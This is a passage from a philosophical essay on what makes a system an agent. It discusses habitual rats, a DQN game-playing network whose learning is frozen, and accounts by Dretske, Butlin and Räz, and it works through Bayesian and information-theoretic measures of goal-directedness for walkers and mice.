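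The name of his lowest tier, "goal-directed agency", can be confusing because psychologists who run devaluation tests use "goal-directed" for something more demanding. A lizard could be goal-directed in his sense and still fail a devaluation test.

Tomasello doesn't count purely reflexive behaviour, such as breathing and swallowing, as agency. Natural selection can fix these responses in advance because the situations that call for them are predictable, whereas he thinks agency evolved for unpredictable situations. This gives him a reason to exclude reflexes, but it's less clear how he can exclude a thermostat. He uses the thermostat as a model of feedback control, and its switch makes something like a go/no-go decision. He can reply that a thermostat has no psychology and makes no informed decisions, but then he is relying on those requirements, rather than on feedback control, to exclude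 it.

*Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* objects that Tomasello has no good reason to start with reptiles, since many fish and invertebrates also behave in sophisticated ways. The digger wasp supports this objection. She checks several nests and brings each the amount of food it needs, which takes more than a reflex, even if she can also get caught in a loop at the entrance.

### Whether a habitual rat is still an agent

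An overtrained rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it dislikes is no longer pressing to get the food. Some would say that the lever now triggers the pressing, which is no longer an action at all. Heyes and Dickinson's standard only partly supports that conclusion, since it rules out a desire for the food as the explanation but leaves open what else might explain the pressing.

The rat might still have a smaller goal, which is to get the lever down. It has to reach the lever from wherever it is, and it presumably adjusts its movements along the way, as Dennett expected of his mouse when the bar moved. Attributing this new goal to the rat is a little like adjusting the lectern's beliefs to fit wherever it ends up, but the new attribution makes predictions that could fail. For example, the rat should take a different route if something blocks the usual one, which the devaluation experiments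 don't test.

On a historical view, an animal's goals come from what was rewarded during its learning. The rat presses because pressing used to bring food, so the pressing may still be aimed at food that the rat now avoids. This is an odd result, but defenders of the view could accept it and say that the rat's goal conflicts with its present wants. I find it more natural to say that the food explains how the habit formed, and that the rat no longer presses to get it.

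One commenter on *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* objects to tying goals to planning. Very capable game-playing programs trained without a model still seem to pursue something, and the commenter thinks there is no sharp line between habitual and goal-directed thinking. A person who gets out of a simple maze by keeping one hand on the wall has a goal and needs no map. This is a fair point about behaviour, but a system can appear to pursue an outcome only because nobody has yet changed what that outcome is worth, as the devaluation test does.

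A better reason to still count the habitual rat as an agent is that its habit can change with results, as it did for the rats that pressed less once the bad pellets arrived. The rat also eats, avoids the food that made it ill, and may choose sensibly at another lever. The people who answered by habit when they had to hurry, and by their goals when they didn't, were agents throughout, although their hurried answers didn't draw on everything they could do.

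That defence depends on what else the animal can do. It doesn't apply to a game-playing network whose designers have switched off its learning, because no result can change the network's routine and it has no other abilities.

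## A game-playing network whose learning has been switched off

In 2015, Google DeepMind published DQN (deep Q-network), a program that learned to play 49 Atari video games using only the screen image and the score. Across these games, it reached a level comparable to a professional human games tester's. Far stronger game-playing programs exist now, but DQN is a convenient example because its learning rule fits on one line and its designers tested it with learning switched off.

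DQN learned each game separately. Butlin notes that training it on another game made it lose the ability to play the first. A DQN that can play one game therefore has no other abilities to rely on, unlike the rat that keeps pressing its lever out of habit.

### How DQN used its errors

At each step, DQN's network receives the latest screens and outputs a number for every available action, such as pushing the joystick left. This number, Q(s, a), is the network's estimate of the points that will follow if the program takes action a in situation s, with later points counting for slightly less. During training, the program usually took the action with the highest number and sometimes took one at random. Early random actions help a program discover useful behaviour, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical introduction.

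The program learned from an error term:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward, here the change in score. s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the action with the highest estimate in that situation. γ is the discount on later points. It was 0.99 in the 2015 settings, which *Dopamine* (2018), a paper about research software, reproduces. The error is R + γQ(s′, a′), what the action now seems to have been worth, minus Q(s, a), the earlier estimate. When the error is positive, the result was better than expected, and training raises the estimate.

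Imagine a small game in which the player can eat an apple, which earns 1 point and ends the game, or pick up a key, which earns nothing but opens a chest worth 10 points. All the estimates start at zero, and each update moves an estimate halfway towards its new value. (DQN itself learned in far smaller steps.) In one game, the player happens to pick up the key and open the chest. The error for opening the chest is

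10 + 0.99 × 0 − 0 = 10

so that estimate rises to 5. In the next game, the player picks up the key again. This earns no points, but it leads to a chest with an estimate of 5, so the error for picking up the key is

0 + 0.99 × 5 − 0 = 4.95

and the key's estimate rises to about 2.5. The apple's estimate can never exceed 1, so the program will now prefer the key. It has learned the key's instrumental value, the worth the key has through what it makes possible later.

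After enough games, the chest's estimate will be close to 10. If somebody then empties the chest, the error for opening it is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10, and the estimate drops to 5. After several more empty chests, the key's estimate falls too, and the program starts choosing the apple instead.

DQN therefore monitored its outcomes and detected errors during training, but a separate training program, not the network, calculated the errors and adjusted the network's connections, mostly some time after the event. With the settings in *Dopamine*, this program stored up to a million past moves and learned from a random 32 of them after every fourth action. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that switching off this replay of past moves severely damaged DQN's performance.

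### What is left after training

DQN's published scores came from frozen policies. *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015) explains that the designers trained DQN once on each game for 200 million frames, tested it every 4 million frames and kept the best-scoring connection strengths. They reported that version's average score over 30 test episodes. The program did nothing for a random number of steps, from 1 to 30, at the start of each episode. The Atari simulator always responds to the same moves in the same way, so without these delays a program might have scored well by repeating a fixed sequence, like the corridor robot with its five blind commands.

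In a test, the network still received the screens and output its estimates, and the program still took the action with the highest estimate, except for the 5% of the time when it acted at random. But nothing compared the estimates with the results. If someone emptied the chest in the small game after training, a frozen network would keep steering the player to the key in every game. It would have state feedback, so it might well steer round an obstacle on the way, but it would have no error detection.

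A frozen DQN still produces estimates of the score it can expect, whereas the Delft drone's controller outputs only motor commands. Detecting an error requires comparing such an estimate with the actual result. A programmer could add a few lines of code that calculate the error term during play and sound an alarm when results keep falling short, without changing any of the network's connections. The system would then detect errors but not learn from them. Switching off DQN's learning therefore removed both error detection and learning, and anyone who thinks it ended DQN's agency has to say which loss was responsible.

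### Dretske's bird and an image classifier

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that learning is what turns behaviour into action. Butlin sets out his account as three conditions that an output must meet to be an action:

1. The system has an internal state that correlates with some feature of its surroundings.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with the feature.

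Suppose a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and learning connects that state to pecking. In Dretske's view, the state then becomes something like a belief that red pellets are ahead, and it makes the bird peck because of what it indicates. He would not say this of a thermostat, because its makers connected the temperature reading to the switch. He also discussed the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Something inside the plant must correlate with the season, but the plant didn't learn to respond to it.

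None of these conditions requires the bird to keep learning, so a frozen DQN can meet them. Some pattern of activity in the network correlates with, say, a ball's position, and training connected that pattern to a joystick movement because of the correlation.

Butlin objects that systems that aren't agents can meet Dretske's conditions. His example is AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. It was trained by supervised learning, in which a program shows the network an example, compares its answer with the correct one and adjusts its connections to reduce the difference. After training, pictures of pandas produce a characteristic pattern of activity in AlexNet, and this pattern leads to the answer "panda" because it correlates with pandas. AlexNet meets all three conditions, but Butlin says that it pursues no goal and that nobody would naturally call it an agent.

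A defender of Dretske could accept that AlexNet acts, in a very thin sense, when it labels a panda. But then spam filters and translation programs would act too, and "agent" would mean little more than "trained network". Butlin can support his objection by pointing to a difference in how the two networks learned. DQN's moves change what it faces next, and its training took this into account, whereas AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

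In each update, DQN's training program treats R + γQ(s′, a′) as a fixed label and moves the network's estimate towards it, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains. AlexNet's training program also moves the network's answer towards a label, but DQN's label includes the term γQ(s′, a′), an estimate of what the action has made possible. If γ were zero, picking up the key would always have a value of zero, and the program would learn to eat the apple.

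### Butlin's instrumental view

Butlin concludes that something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. It responds selectively to its inputs, at least some of the time, because of a process that includes learning.
2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. In other words, information about how outputs affect later inputs influences the process, and the process works to increase some kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

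Butlin means these as one requirement, that the system learned to produce its outputs because of what they lead to. He doesn't count a robot programmed with an efficient route through a maze as an agent, because it didn't learn its moves, even though they have instrumental value. Nor does he count a program that learns which slot machine pays best, because its choices don't change the situation it will face next.

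He also excludes programs that plan with a model their programmers supplied. This seems to rule out the chess programs Dennett discussed in 1971, which hadn't learned to pursue the goal of winning.

A system can meet the second condition without representing the consequences of its actions. In a method called Monte Carlo control, a program plays many complete games and averages the points that followed each action in each situation. It never works out which situation an action leads to. Butlin still counts it as an agent, since the averages depend on the situations its actions led to.

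Butlin's account of goals starts from an analogy between learning and natural selection. Both preserve features of a system because of their effects, which is a common explanation of how a heart gets its function. But persisting because of an effect is not enough to give a feature a function. In a well-known counterexample, a gas hose keeps leaking because the fumes overcome everyone who comes to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Butlin thinks learned features are better candidates for having functions than the leak is, partly because evolution or a designer gave the learning process itself a function.

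Parts of a system can have functions, but a goal belongs to the whole system. In AlexNet, training gave combinations of connections the function of producing correct labels. Training DQN also made it possible to explain a move by its contribution to the score over an entire game. For Butlin, attributing a goal to a system means giving this kind of explanation.

### Must an agent still be able to learn?

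Butlin rejects the rival view that an agent is anything that can currently learn from instrumental value, though he grants that it has some attraction. On this view, DQN was already an agent before its first game, when it pressed buttons at random, and stopped being one when its training ended.

On Butlin's own account, an agent is something that performs actions, and an action is an output with the right sort of cause. A frozen DQN picks up the key because of the same learning history as before its designers froze it, so it is still acting. Before training, its moves had no such history. Butlin infers that DQN became an agent gradually, as learning came to explain more of what it did.

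The rival view that an agent must still be learning has the strange implication that an engineer could end DQN's agency by disabling its updates and restore it a minute later by enabling them, without changing any of its moves in between. The view also seems wrong about people, since someone who lost the ability to learn anything new would still be acting when they made a cup of tea.

A system's current ability to learn may still matter for other reasons. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticise their field's habit of designing agents that find a solution to a task and then stop learning. They want researchers to treat learning as continual adaptation. But they also use the word "agents" for systems that stop learning, so their complaint concerns which agents are worth studying. Kenton and colleagues' definition is closer to the view Butlin rejects,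 since it depends on whether a system would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects.

An account of action could also focus on what happens just before an output, such as reasoning about what to do. Butlin replies that neither AlexNet nor DQN does much reasoning before producing an output, so such an account would have trouble telling them apart. This reply will persuade only people who already think DQN is an agent and AlexNet is not, because anyone who requires reasoning can say that neither is an agent.

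### Copies that make the same moves

Philosophers test the idea that an agent's history matters by imagining duplicates, which always make the same moves but came about in different ways.

Suppose someone records a frozen DQN's move for each of millions of screens and trains a new network by supervised learning to make the same moves. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, however well it plays. DQN made the recorded moves because of their instrumental value, but the copy's training did not depend on that value and would have worked the same way if the moves had been pointless.

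Donald Davidson's swampman is a perfect replica of a living adult, formed by chance in a swamp. Butlin accepts that the replica would not be an agent at first. It could presumably become one by learning, as DQN did. A frozen network whose connection strengths were generated at random and happened to match DQN's could never become an agent in this way.

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of a limited length, and the machine finds one that begins like the current conversation and gives the next line. Block thought the machine would have no intelligence of its own. One could likewise replace DQN with a table listing its move for every possible input. DQN's input is four greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels, and each pixel has 256 possible shades, so the number of entries in a complete table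 would be about 68,000 digits long.

In the table below, the columns after the first are tests of agency that correspond to Dennett's view, Dretske's, Butlin's and the rival view that Butlin rejects.

| System | A goal predicts its moves | It learned its responses | It learned from what actions make possible | It can still learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN before training | No | No | No | Yes |
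| Frozen DQN | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervised copy | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Chance duplicate | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lookup table | Yes | No | No | No |

The last four systems would play identically if the supervised copy were perfect. In practice, the copy would probably make different moves on screens unlike any in the recordings, and an observer who assumed its goal was to score points might then predict its moves less well.

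Ordinary file copying is a harder case for Butlin. Engineers usually train a network once and then install its connection strengths on many machines. Butlin says his claims concern particular running systems, and a newly installed copy of DQN has never learned anything. If it isn't an agent, then hardly any trained network in use is one. If it is an agent because its moves trace back to DQN's learning, the supervised copy's moves trace back to the same learning, only less directly. Butlin could answer that the supervised copy also went through another learning process, of the wrong kind. The two copies do differ in that way, but it is hard to see why the copying method should decide which machine is an agent.

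The lookup table also fails Butlin's test, because of where its entries came from, whereas Block objected to the way his machine works. A program could play the game with the apple and the key using a table of three numbers instead of a network, and fill in the table by learning from its errors. Butlin's conditions would make that program an agent, even after its designer froze the table. Someone who thinks that looking up an answer can never be an action should reject that verdict.

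### A database that adapts

In *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, Räz (2016) reaches a conclusion close to Butlin's by a different argument. He argues that an agent must have control over what it does and must acquire this control by learning, a thesis he calls "No Agency Without Learning".

Räz illustrates this with a game in which an attacker shows an arrow pointing left or right and then moves one step. A defending program has to move the same way to block the attack. It starts by guessing, and each successful block makes it more likely to respond the same way to the same arrow. Räz compares this learning program with a hard-wired one that moves in the direction of the arrow from the beginning. The hard-wired program plays perfectly, but its designers settled every move, so he does not count it as an agent.

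After 250 rounds, the arrows reverse their meaning. The hard-wired program's success rate drops from 100% to zero and stays there. The success rate of one version of the learning program falls from over 90% to under 10%, then recovers to its earlier level. If someone switched off that program's learning just before the reversal, its success rate would presumably fall just as far and never recover.

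Räz then improves the hard-wired program so that it repeats a response that worked and switches after one that failed. This version copes with the reversal too, and by the definitions used here, it detects errors. Räz still denies that it is an agent, because its designers anticipated what could happen and specified how it would respond. He calls it a database with an output stored for every possible history.

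This comparison is less clear than Räz suggests. Any learning program with fixed random choices also produces one definite output for each possible history, so a big enough database could reproduce all its outputs. The difference must lie in how the program produces its outputs or where they came from, as it does with Block's machine.

Räz also argues that learning is the only feasible way to build a program that copes with complicated surroundings, because a database of stored routes would become too large. On a square grid with n cells on each side, a database of the shortest routes to every possible target needs n² − 1 routes. If walls can appear anywhere, the number of possible layouts grows exponentially with the number of cells. The argument is a good reason to expect capable systems to have learned, but it doesn't show that learning is part of what makes them agents.

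Räz's account does not clearly settle whether a frozen DQN is an agent. The network acquired its responses by learning, as his main thesis about acquiring control requires, which supports Butlin's verdict. But when Räz explains why the database is not an agent, he adds that the mechanism producing an agent's actions should be able to change through interaction with its environment. A frozen network's mechanism can't, which supports the rival view.

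### Why learning, and not evolution or design?

Dretske, Butlin and Räz all treat learning as special. Butlin reports that Dennett (1991) asked why in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*. Evolution or a designer can also connect an internal state to the right behaviour because of what the state indicates.

One argument for requiring learning is that thermostats and the scarlet gilia would otherwise be agents. Butlin finds this argument unsatisfying, and it shows only that Dretske needs some further condition. Bennett's unity condition rules out the thermostat without requiring learning, and it allows goals in the animals he imagines, which have a huge stock of responses but can't learn.

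Butlin's other answer is that an agent should be autonomous, meaning somewhat independent of what its designers knew. DQN's designers didn't program a strategy for each of the 49 games, so the strategies it found were not theirs. Dennett seems to have had some sympathy with this idea. Räz cites a 2003 book in which Dennett described learning as a process in which designers gradually hand over control to an artificial agent.

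A digger wasp has no designer whose knowledge she could depend on, so Butlin widens the requirement to cover cases like hers. A system must now be independent of whatever information shaped its initial form. But this raises Dennett's question again, because it is not obvious why information from an animal's own past should make it an agent when information from its ancestors' past does not.

The question is especially hard to answer for a frozen network. DQN finished learning before the 30 test episodes began, just as the wasp's evolution was over before she hatched. DQN was also partly the product of a kind of selection, because its designers tested many versions and kept the best. Butlin says early in his paper that a history of learning "or selection of a particular kind" might give a system goals, though his two conditions mention only learning. He could naturally extend his view to allow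 selection that is sensitive to what actions make possible, but he would then have to explain why the scarlet gilia, whose flowers presumably change colour because of what this leads to, is still not an agent.

### Other verdicts on frozen policies

The strongest claim for systems like DQN is that they can have intentions. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2022, released in 2025), Ashton and Franklin compare such systems to fast, intuitive human thinking. They say that once learning ends, the system chooses an action just by looking it up. But people also do many things intentionally without deliberating.

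Ashton and Franklin apply a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff, under which someone intends a result if they want it, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. They suggest that the reward counts as the want, and that the system might count as having the belief if training made an action more likely because it tended to bring the result about. They admit that this may stretch "belief" too far, because a system without a model can't predict what its action will do.

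Ashton and Franklin also consider Duff's test of failure, under which people intend an effect if they would see their action as a failure without it. This test seems to require error detection, which a frozen DQN lacks. They suggest using the system's estimates of future reward to test for something like disappointment. The alarm described earlier would do this, since a run of negative errors means that the score keeps falling short of DQN's estimates. They conclude that such systems may count as having intentions only when considered together with the environment that trained them. That conclusion requires no monitoring during play, but it attributes the intention partly to a training environment that is no longer there.

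Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that artificial systems trained by reinforcement learning can be minimal agents, and that those that plan, using a model to search ahead, can do something like act for reasons. DQN has no such model, so it would qualify only as a minimal agent. *Agency as a functional kind* treats modelling the outcomes of alternative actions as essential to agency itself. DQN estimates points for every action, including those it doesn't take, but it doesn't predict what else would happen.

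Neither account requires outcome monitoring, because a system can forecast a result without checking whether it happened. A planner whose model is also frozen may keep forecasting 10 points from an empty chest.

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, explicitly separate agency from self-monitoring. They call a system an agent if it meets three conditions:

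1. The situation doesn't completely determine the action.
2. The action affects what happens next.
3. Predicting the outcome from the situation and action is not exactly as uncertain as working backwards from the outcome.

They tested frozen policies that control a simulated running animal and found that the policies met all three conditions. They concluded that the policies had agency but not intelligence, because intelligence also requires a system to monitor how well its observations and actions predict what follows, and to adapt when the predictions get worse.

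Hafez and colleagues built a separate monitor that does the first of these jobs. They disturbed the runner in eight ways, such as changing gravity or adding noise to its observations. Over 168 trials, the monitor detected 89% of the disturbances, whereas watching for a fall in reward detected 44%. The monitor is close to a novelty detector, since it registers departures from the usual relation between actions and results. The frozen policies kept acting without the monitor, so on this theory an agent can lack one.

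Under their first condition, DQN would not be an agent if it always took the action with the highest estimate, because the screens would determine its every move. In a game with four possible actions, choosing at random 5% of the time adds about 0.29 bits of uncertainty, which is enough to meet the condition. But the random moves are the ones that DQN's training does least to explain. An observer who described the screens more coarsely might find some uncertainty in the moves even without the randomness. Whether DQN counted as an agent would then depend on the observer's description, which fits the general thesis of *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*.

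*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper about AI assistants, gives the strictest of these accounts on monitoring. It defines an agent by five elements: standing intentions, perception of its situation, a way of judging what matters, selection of behaviour within constraints, and feedback with revision. A system may have some of these only in part, but it is not an agent if any is missing. Ferreira gives a game-playing system that learns by playing against itself as an example of an autonomous agent. A frozen DQN would not meet the definition, because it does not revise anything in response to the results of its moves.

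Even this definition doesn't strictly require a system's connections to change. In Ferreira's formula, the result of an action updates both the system's state, which includes its memory, and its learned parameters. A network with fixed connections could perhaps partly meet the feedback condition by recording what its actions achieved and using that record to choose its next action. DQN's network keeps no such record during play, but a language model agent can.

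## A walker in a maze: calculating whether a goal explains its path

Dennett never said how well a goal has to predict a system's behaviour, or what other explanation it has to outperform. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned this into a calculation. An observer watches something move around a maze and compares how well a goal predicts its path with how well a simple rule of reaction predicts it.

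Orseau and colleagues call a system a "device" when the observer describes it by its input-output map, which gives its response to each input, and an "agent" when the observer describes it by what it optimises. One system can fit both descriptions.

They take three examples from Dennett. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give the curve directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set point" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, for which they chose the policy network in AlphaGo, a program for the board game go. The network can play at a high level without searching ahead. A description of its input-output map would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at go"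 takes six words. So a system that only executes a policy can be a very good candidate for being described as having a goal.

To weigh the descriptions against each other, Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If the observer starts out thinking that "agent" and "device" are equally likely, then

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / (P(path | agent) + P(path | device))

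P(path | agent) is the average of the path's probability under each goal the observer considers, weighted by how plausible that goal was beforehand. P(path | device) is the same kind of average over rules of reaction. The averaging prevents an observer from getting full credit for a goal chosen afterwards to fit the path, which was the problem in the lectern example.

### Five moves on a grid

Suppose a walker on a grid of 25 cells makes five moves, each from a different cell, and has four options every time. The device hypothesis is that the walker follows a table with one move written in for each cell. An observer who has no idea what the table contains can only fill it in at random, cell by cell. The probability that this produces the five observed moves is

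(1/4)⁵ = 1/1024 ≈ 0.001

The agent hypothesis is that the walker is heading for one of the 25 cells and makes the best move towards it with probability 0.9. If one particular cell makes all five moves the best ones, that goal contributes

1/25 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.024

That is about 24 times as high. If both explanations were equally likely at the start, the probability of "agent" is now about 0.96. The actual figure is slightly higher, because neighbouring goals would predict some of the same moves.

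The goal hypothesis starts behind the table by a factor of 25 because it has to specify a destination. Each move it predicts correctly then multiplies its odds relative to the table by 0.9/0.25, or 3.6. Counting only the right destination, the table is still ahead after two moves, and the goal hypothesis is ahead after three.

We can also express this as length in bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Each entry in the table takes two bits, so the five moves take 10. Naming the destination, one cell out of 25, takes 4.6 bits, and allowing for mistakes adds 0.8. A table for the whole grid would take 50 bits, but naming the destination would still take only 4.6.

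The walker may contain only a table, learned in training, that lists a move for each cell, and it would take exactly this path. Anyone who could read the table would predict every move with certainty, which the goal does not allow. The goal is still useful because it is a shorter description. So the figure of 0.96 is not the probability that the walker contains a representation of its destination.

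The goal predicts the walker's moves better than the table only in new situations. If the walker crosses the same five cells again, the observer has already filled in those entries, and the table predicts the moves perfectly. If it starts somewhere else, the observer can only guess the missing entries, and the goal's advantage keeps growing. For the same reason, a rat's thousandth press of the same lever is hardly any evidence that it wants the food.

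### The paths in the maze

Orseau and colleagues tried the calculation on a yellow triangle in a simulated maze with four coloured balloons, each treated as a possible goal. The hypothetical agents know the maze and usually follow a shortest route to their goal, but sometimes make a wrong move. The hypothetical devices react only to what is directly in front of them (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons) and to their own last move. There are 24 combinations of view and last move, with four possible responses to each, so there are 4²⁴ different rules, or more than 100 trillion.

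The experimenter could make the triangle follow any sequence of moves, so the results are about the paths, not what produced them. In the table below, each hypothesis's score is −ln P, where P is the probability of the path under that hypothesis. Lower scores are better, and a difference of 7 means the path is about 1,100 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other.

| Path | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Better description |
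|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Towards magenta, then to green | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 were enough. The goal still explained the path better than a simple reaction did, by odds of about 100,000 to 1, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and a walker that only reacts is unlikely to get there by luck. A goal can therefore explain a path well even when the walker pursues it inefficiently.

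The four goals didn't include avoiding walls, so the calculation never tested whether the wall-follower "wants to avoid walls", as people might say. Orseau and colleagues think its behaviour stops looking like an agent's once one knows the rule, which is to turn when there is a wall in front. This is much like Bennett's reason for denying that a thermostat does what it can to keep the room warm.

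The path that changed direction counts as an agent's only because the agent hypothesis allowed the goal to change, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. Without that allowance, the path's score under the agent hypothesis rises to 92.1, and the device hypothesis fits better because its score is lower. Each change of goal adds a penalty that is fixed before anyone sees the path, so a walker that needed a new goal after every step would soon look like a device. The excuse that the lectern has changed its mind about where the centre of the world is carries no such penalty.

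The verdict on the random walker is misleading on its own. Guessing each of its 100 moves at random from four options would give a log loss of 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is lower than the loss for either hypothesis. The calculation compared only two families of hypotheses and left out the possibility that neither fits, so the probability of 0.92 means that the device hypothesis did slightly less badly than the other.

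### What the observer has to decide first

The choice of devices matters as much as the choice of goals. The devices in the maze couldn't store a route because, unlike the walker with a table, they couldn't read their position. A fairer comparison would include more rules. Ideally, Orseau and colleagues would include every rule a computer can follow and give each one a starting weight of 2^(−length), so that each extra bit in its program halves its weight.

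That creates a new difficulty, since a program made up of a goal and a route planner is also a rule from inputs to outputs. Every agent is therefore also a device, and the agent description's advantage can never exceed the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising rules that take long to compute, which counts against a device that contains a planner. But the agent hypothesis isn't penalised for the time its planning takes, so everything might now look like an agent. They suggest compensating by, for example, doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. They give no independent reason for that amount, and a different penalty could change the conclusion in a close case.

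They accept that the result depends on the observer and call it a subjective probability. The longer the path, the less the starting weights matter, but only among the hypotheses the observer included.

Kenton and colleagues raise two other objections. When a system makes only one either-or choice, the description of its behaviour is already as short as it can be, so citing a goal can't shorten it. And because the calculation uses only what the system actually did, it can attribute a goal to something that produced the outcome by accident, as with the rock that happens to fit the pipe.

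The calculation also models mistakes unrealistically. It assumes that agents make wrong moves at random, but the chess beginners who attack the white queen and get checkmated all make the same mistake. Their goal is to win, and a better model of their play would include what they overlook.

### Scoring a mouse that likes cheese

One can score how well a single goal predicts behaviour instead of choosing between two hypotheses. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) express a goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. They define a system as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimising that function.

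To get a score, they proceed in three steps:

1. For every level of success that a system could reach, find the most random policy that reaches exactly that level. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and how good it is at pursuing it.
2. Among these policies, pick the one that best predicts the actual behaviour.
3. Subtract what someone would score by pure guessing.

For one decision with n options, the score is

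max over π′ of E[ln π′(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

Here s is the situation, d is what the system does, π′ ranges over the policies from the first step, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. If there are several decisions, we add up their terms before choosing the best π′.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The mouse can tell which square has the cheese, and it goes towards it 80% of the time. The policy that best predicts the mouse also does so 80% of the time, and its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Predicting each square with probability 0.5 gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that chose at random would score zero.

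A mouse that always went away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour depends on the cheese just as much. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make such scores negative.

Larger problems allow higher scores, since they offer more chances to collect evidence. The maximum score for the five moves on the grid is 5 × ln 4, or 6.9. An easy goal gives weaker evidence than a difficult one. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small simulated world where the walker has to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 18.9 when it was four squares long.

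A program also searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy. With the four-square goal, it found one that scored 35.4. The policy always headed for the nearest of the four squares, so a narrower goal that included only the nearest squares predicted it better than the reward it was meant to maximise. The score measures how well a goal fits the behaviour, and the best-fitting goal may not be the one the designers intended.

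Unlike Orseau and colleagues' calculation, this one doesn't penalize complicated goals. If the search included goals about the system's own moves, every policy without randomness would get the maximum score for the goal of making exactly the moves it makes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only goals about a chosen set of outcomes, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. But the score can be misleadingly low if nobody thought to include the right outcome.

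### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It begins with three variations on the mouse example.

In the first, there is no cheese, so every route is equally good for getting it, and a mouse that wanders at random does as well as any other. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition is too permissive, because any system would be directed towards anything it can't influence. But MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard grant this in a footnote and reply that zero is also the highest possible score here, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but only in the sense that none of them provides any evidence of a goal.

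The same example raises a better objection. A hungry mouse that searches every corner of an empty maze surely wants cheese, but it scores zero. MacDermott and colleagues can answer that their score measures evidence, and that missing evidence doesn't prove there is no goal. An experimenter could put cheese in the maze or score the mouse on how many corners it searches.

The second variation replaces the mouse with a stone. The stone can't move, so it has only one option, and random behaviour and the best behaviour are the same. Its score has to be zero because ln 1 is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the proof may already deal with this case.

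In the third case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. If the goal is to end up in the hole, every policy does equally well, so only the completely random policy is left after the first step of the calculation, and the score is zero however one models the situation. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the result does depend on the model, because the mouse's choice affects its route into the hole. But the route matters only for a different goal, such as entering from the left, for which a mouse that always went left could get a high score.

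Their argument about how finely to specify a goal is more persuasive. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and we may not know whether it would still come if it could only eat the cheese later. In general, adding a condition to a goal gives a new goal, and the behaviour so far may fit both.

A theorem of MacDermott and colleagues implies that if the mouse's moves affect its hunger only through whether it gets the cheese, the mouse must score at least as high for goals about cheese as for goals about hunger. However long we watch the mouse in that situation, the scores cannot favour hunger over cheese, even if hunger is the only reason it goes to the cheese.

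An experimenter can sometimes tell the two goals apart by changing the situation. If the mouse is fed first, for example, the goals predict different behaviour, which is how outcome devaluation works on rats. Where two goals still predict the same behaviour, Orseau and colleagues' calculation can favour the shorter one because it penalises each added condition. That is a reason to choose the shorter description, but it doesn't prove that the mouse lacks the longer goal. Dennett would say that there may be nothing more to find out about which goal the mouse has.

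Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that these measures assume a single agent whose surroundings don't respond to it strategically. They imagine two mice racing for one piece of cheese. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the best move for each depends on the other's policy. Methods from game theory can handle small cases, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit, but it doesn't show that the quantity being calculated depends on the observer.

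They conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not the system alone. Orseau and colleagues would largely agree. But once observers have chosen their assumptions, the walker's path determines the scores. Any two who accept the same 25 destinations, the same table and the same error rate will get 0.024 and 1/1024 for the five moves.

### Checking the inside against the beliefs

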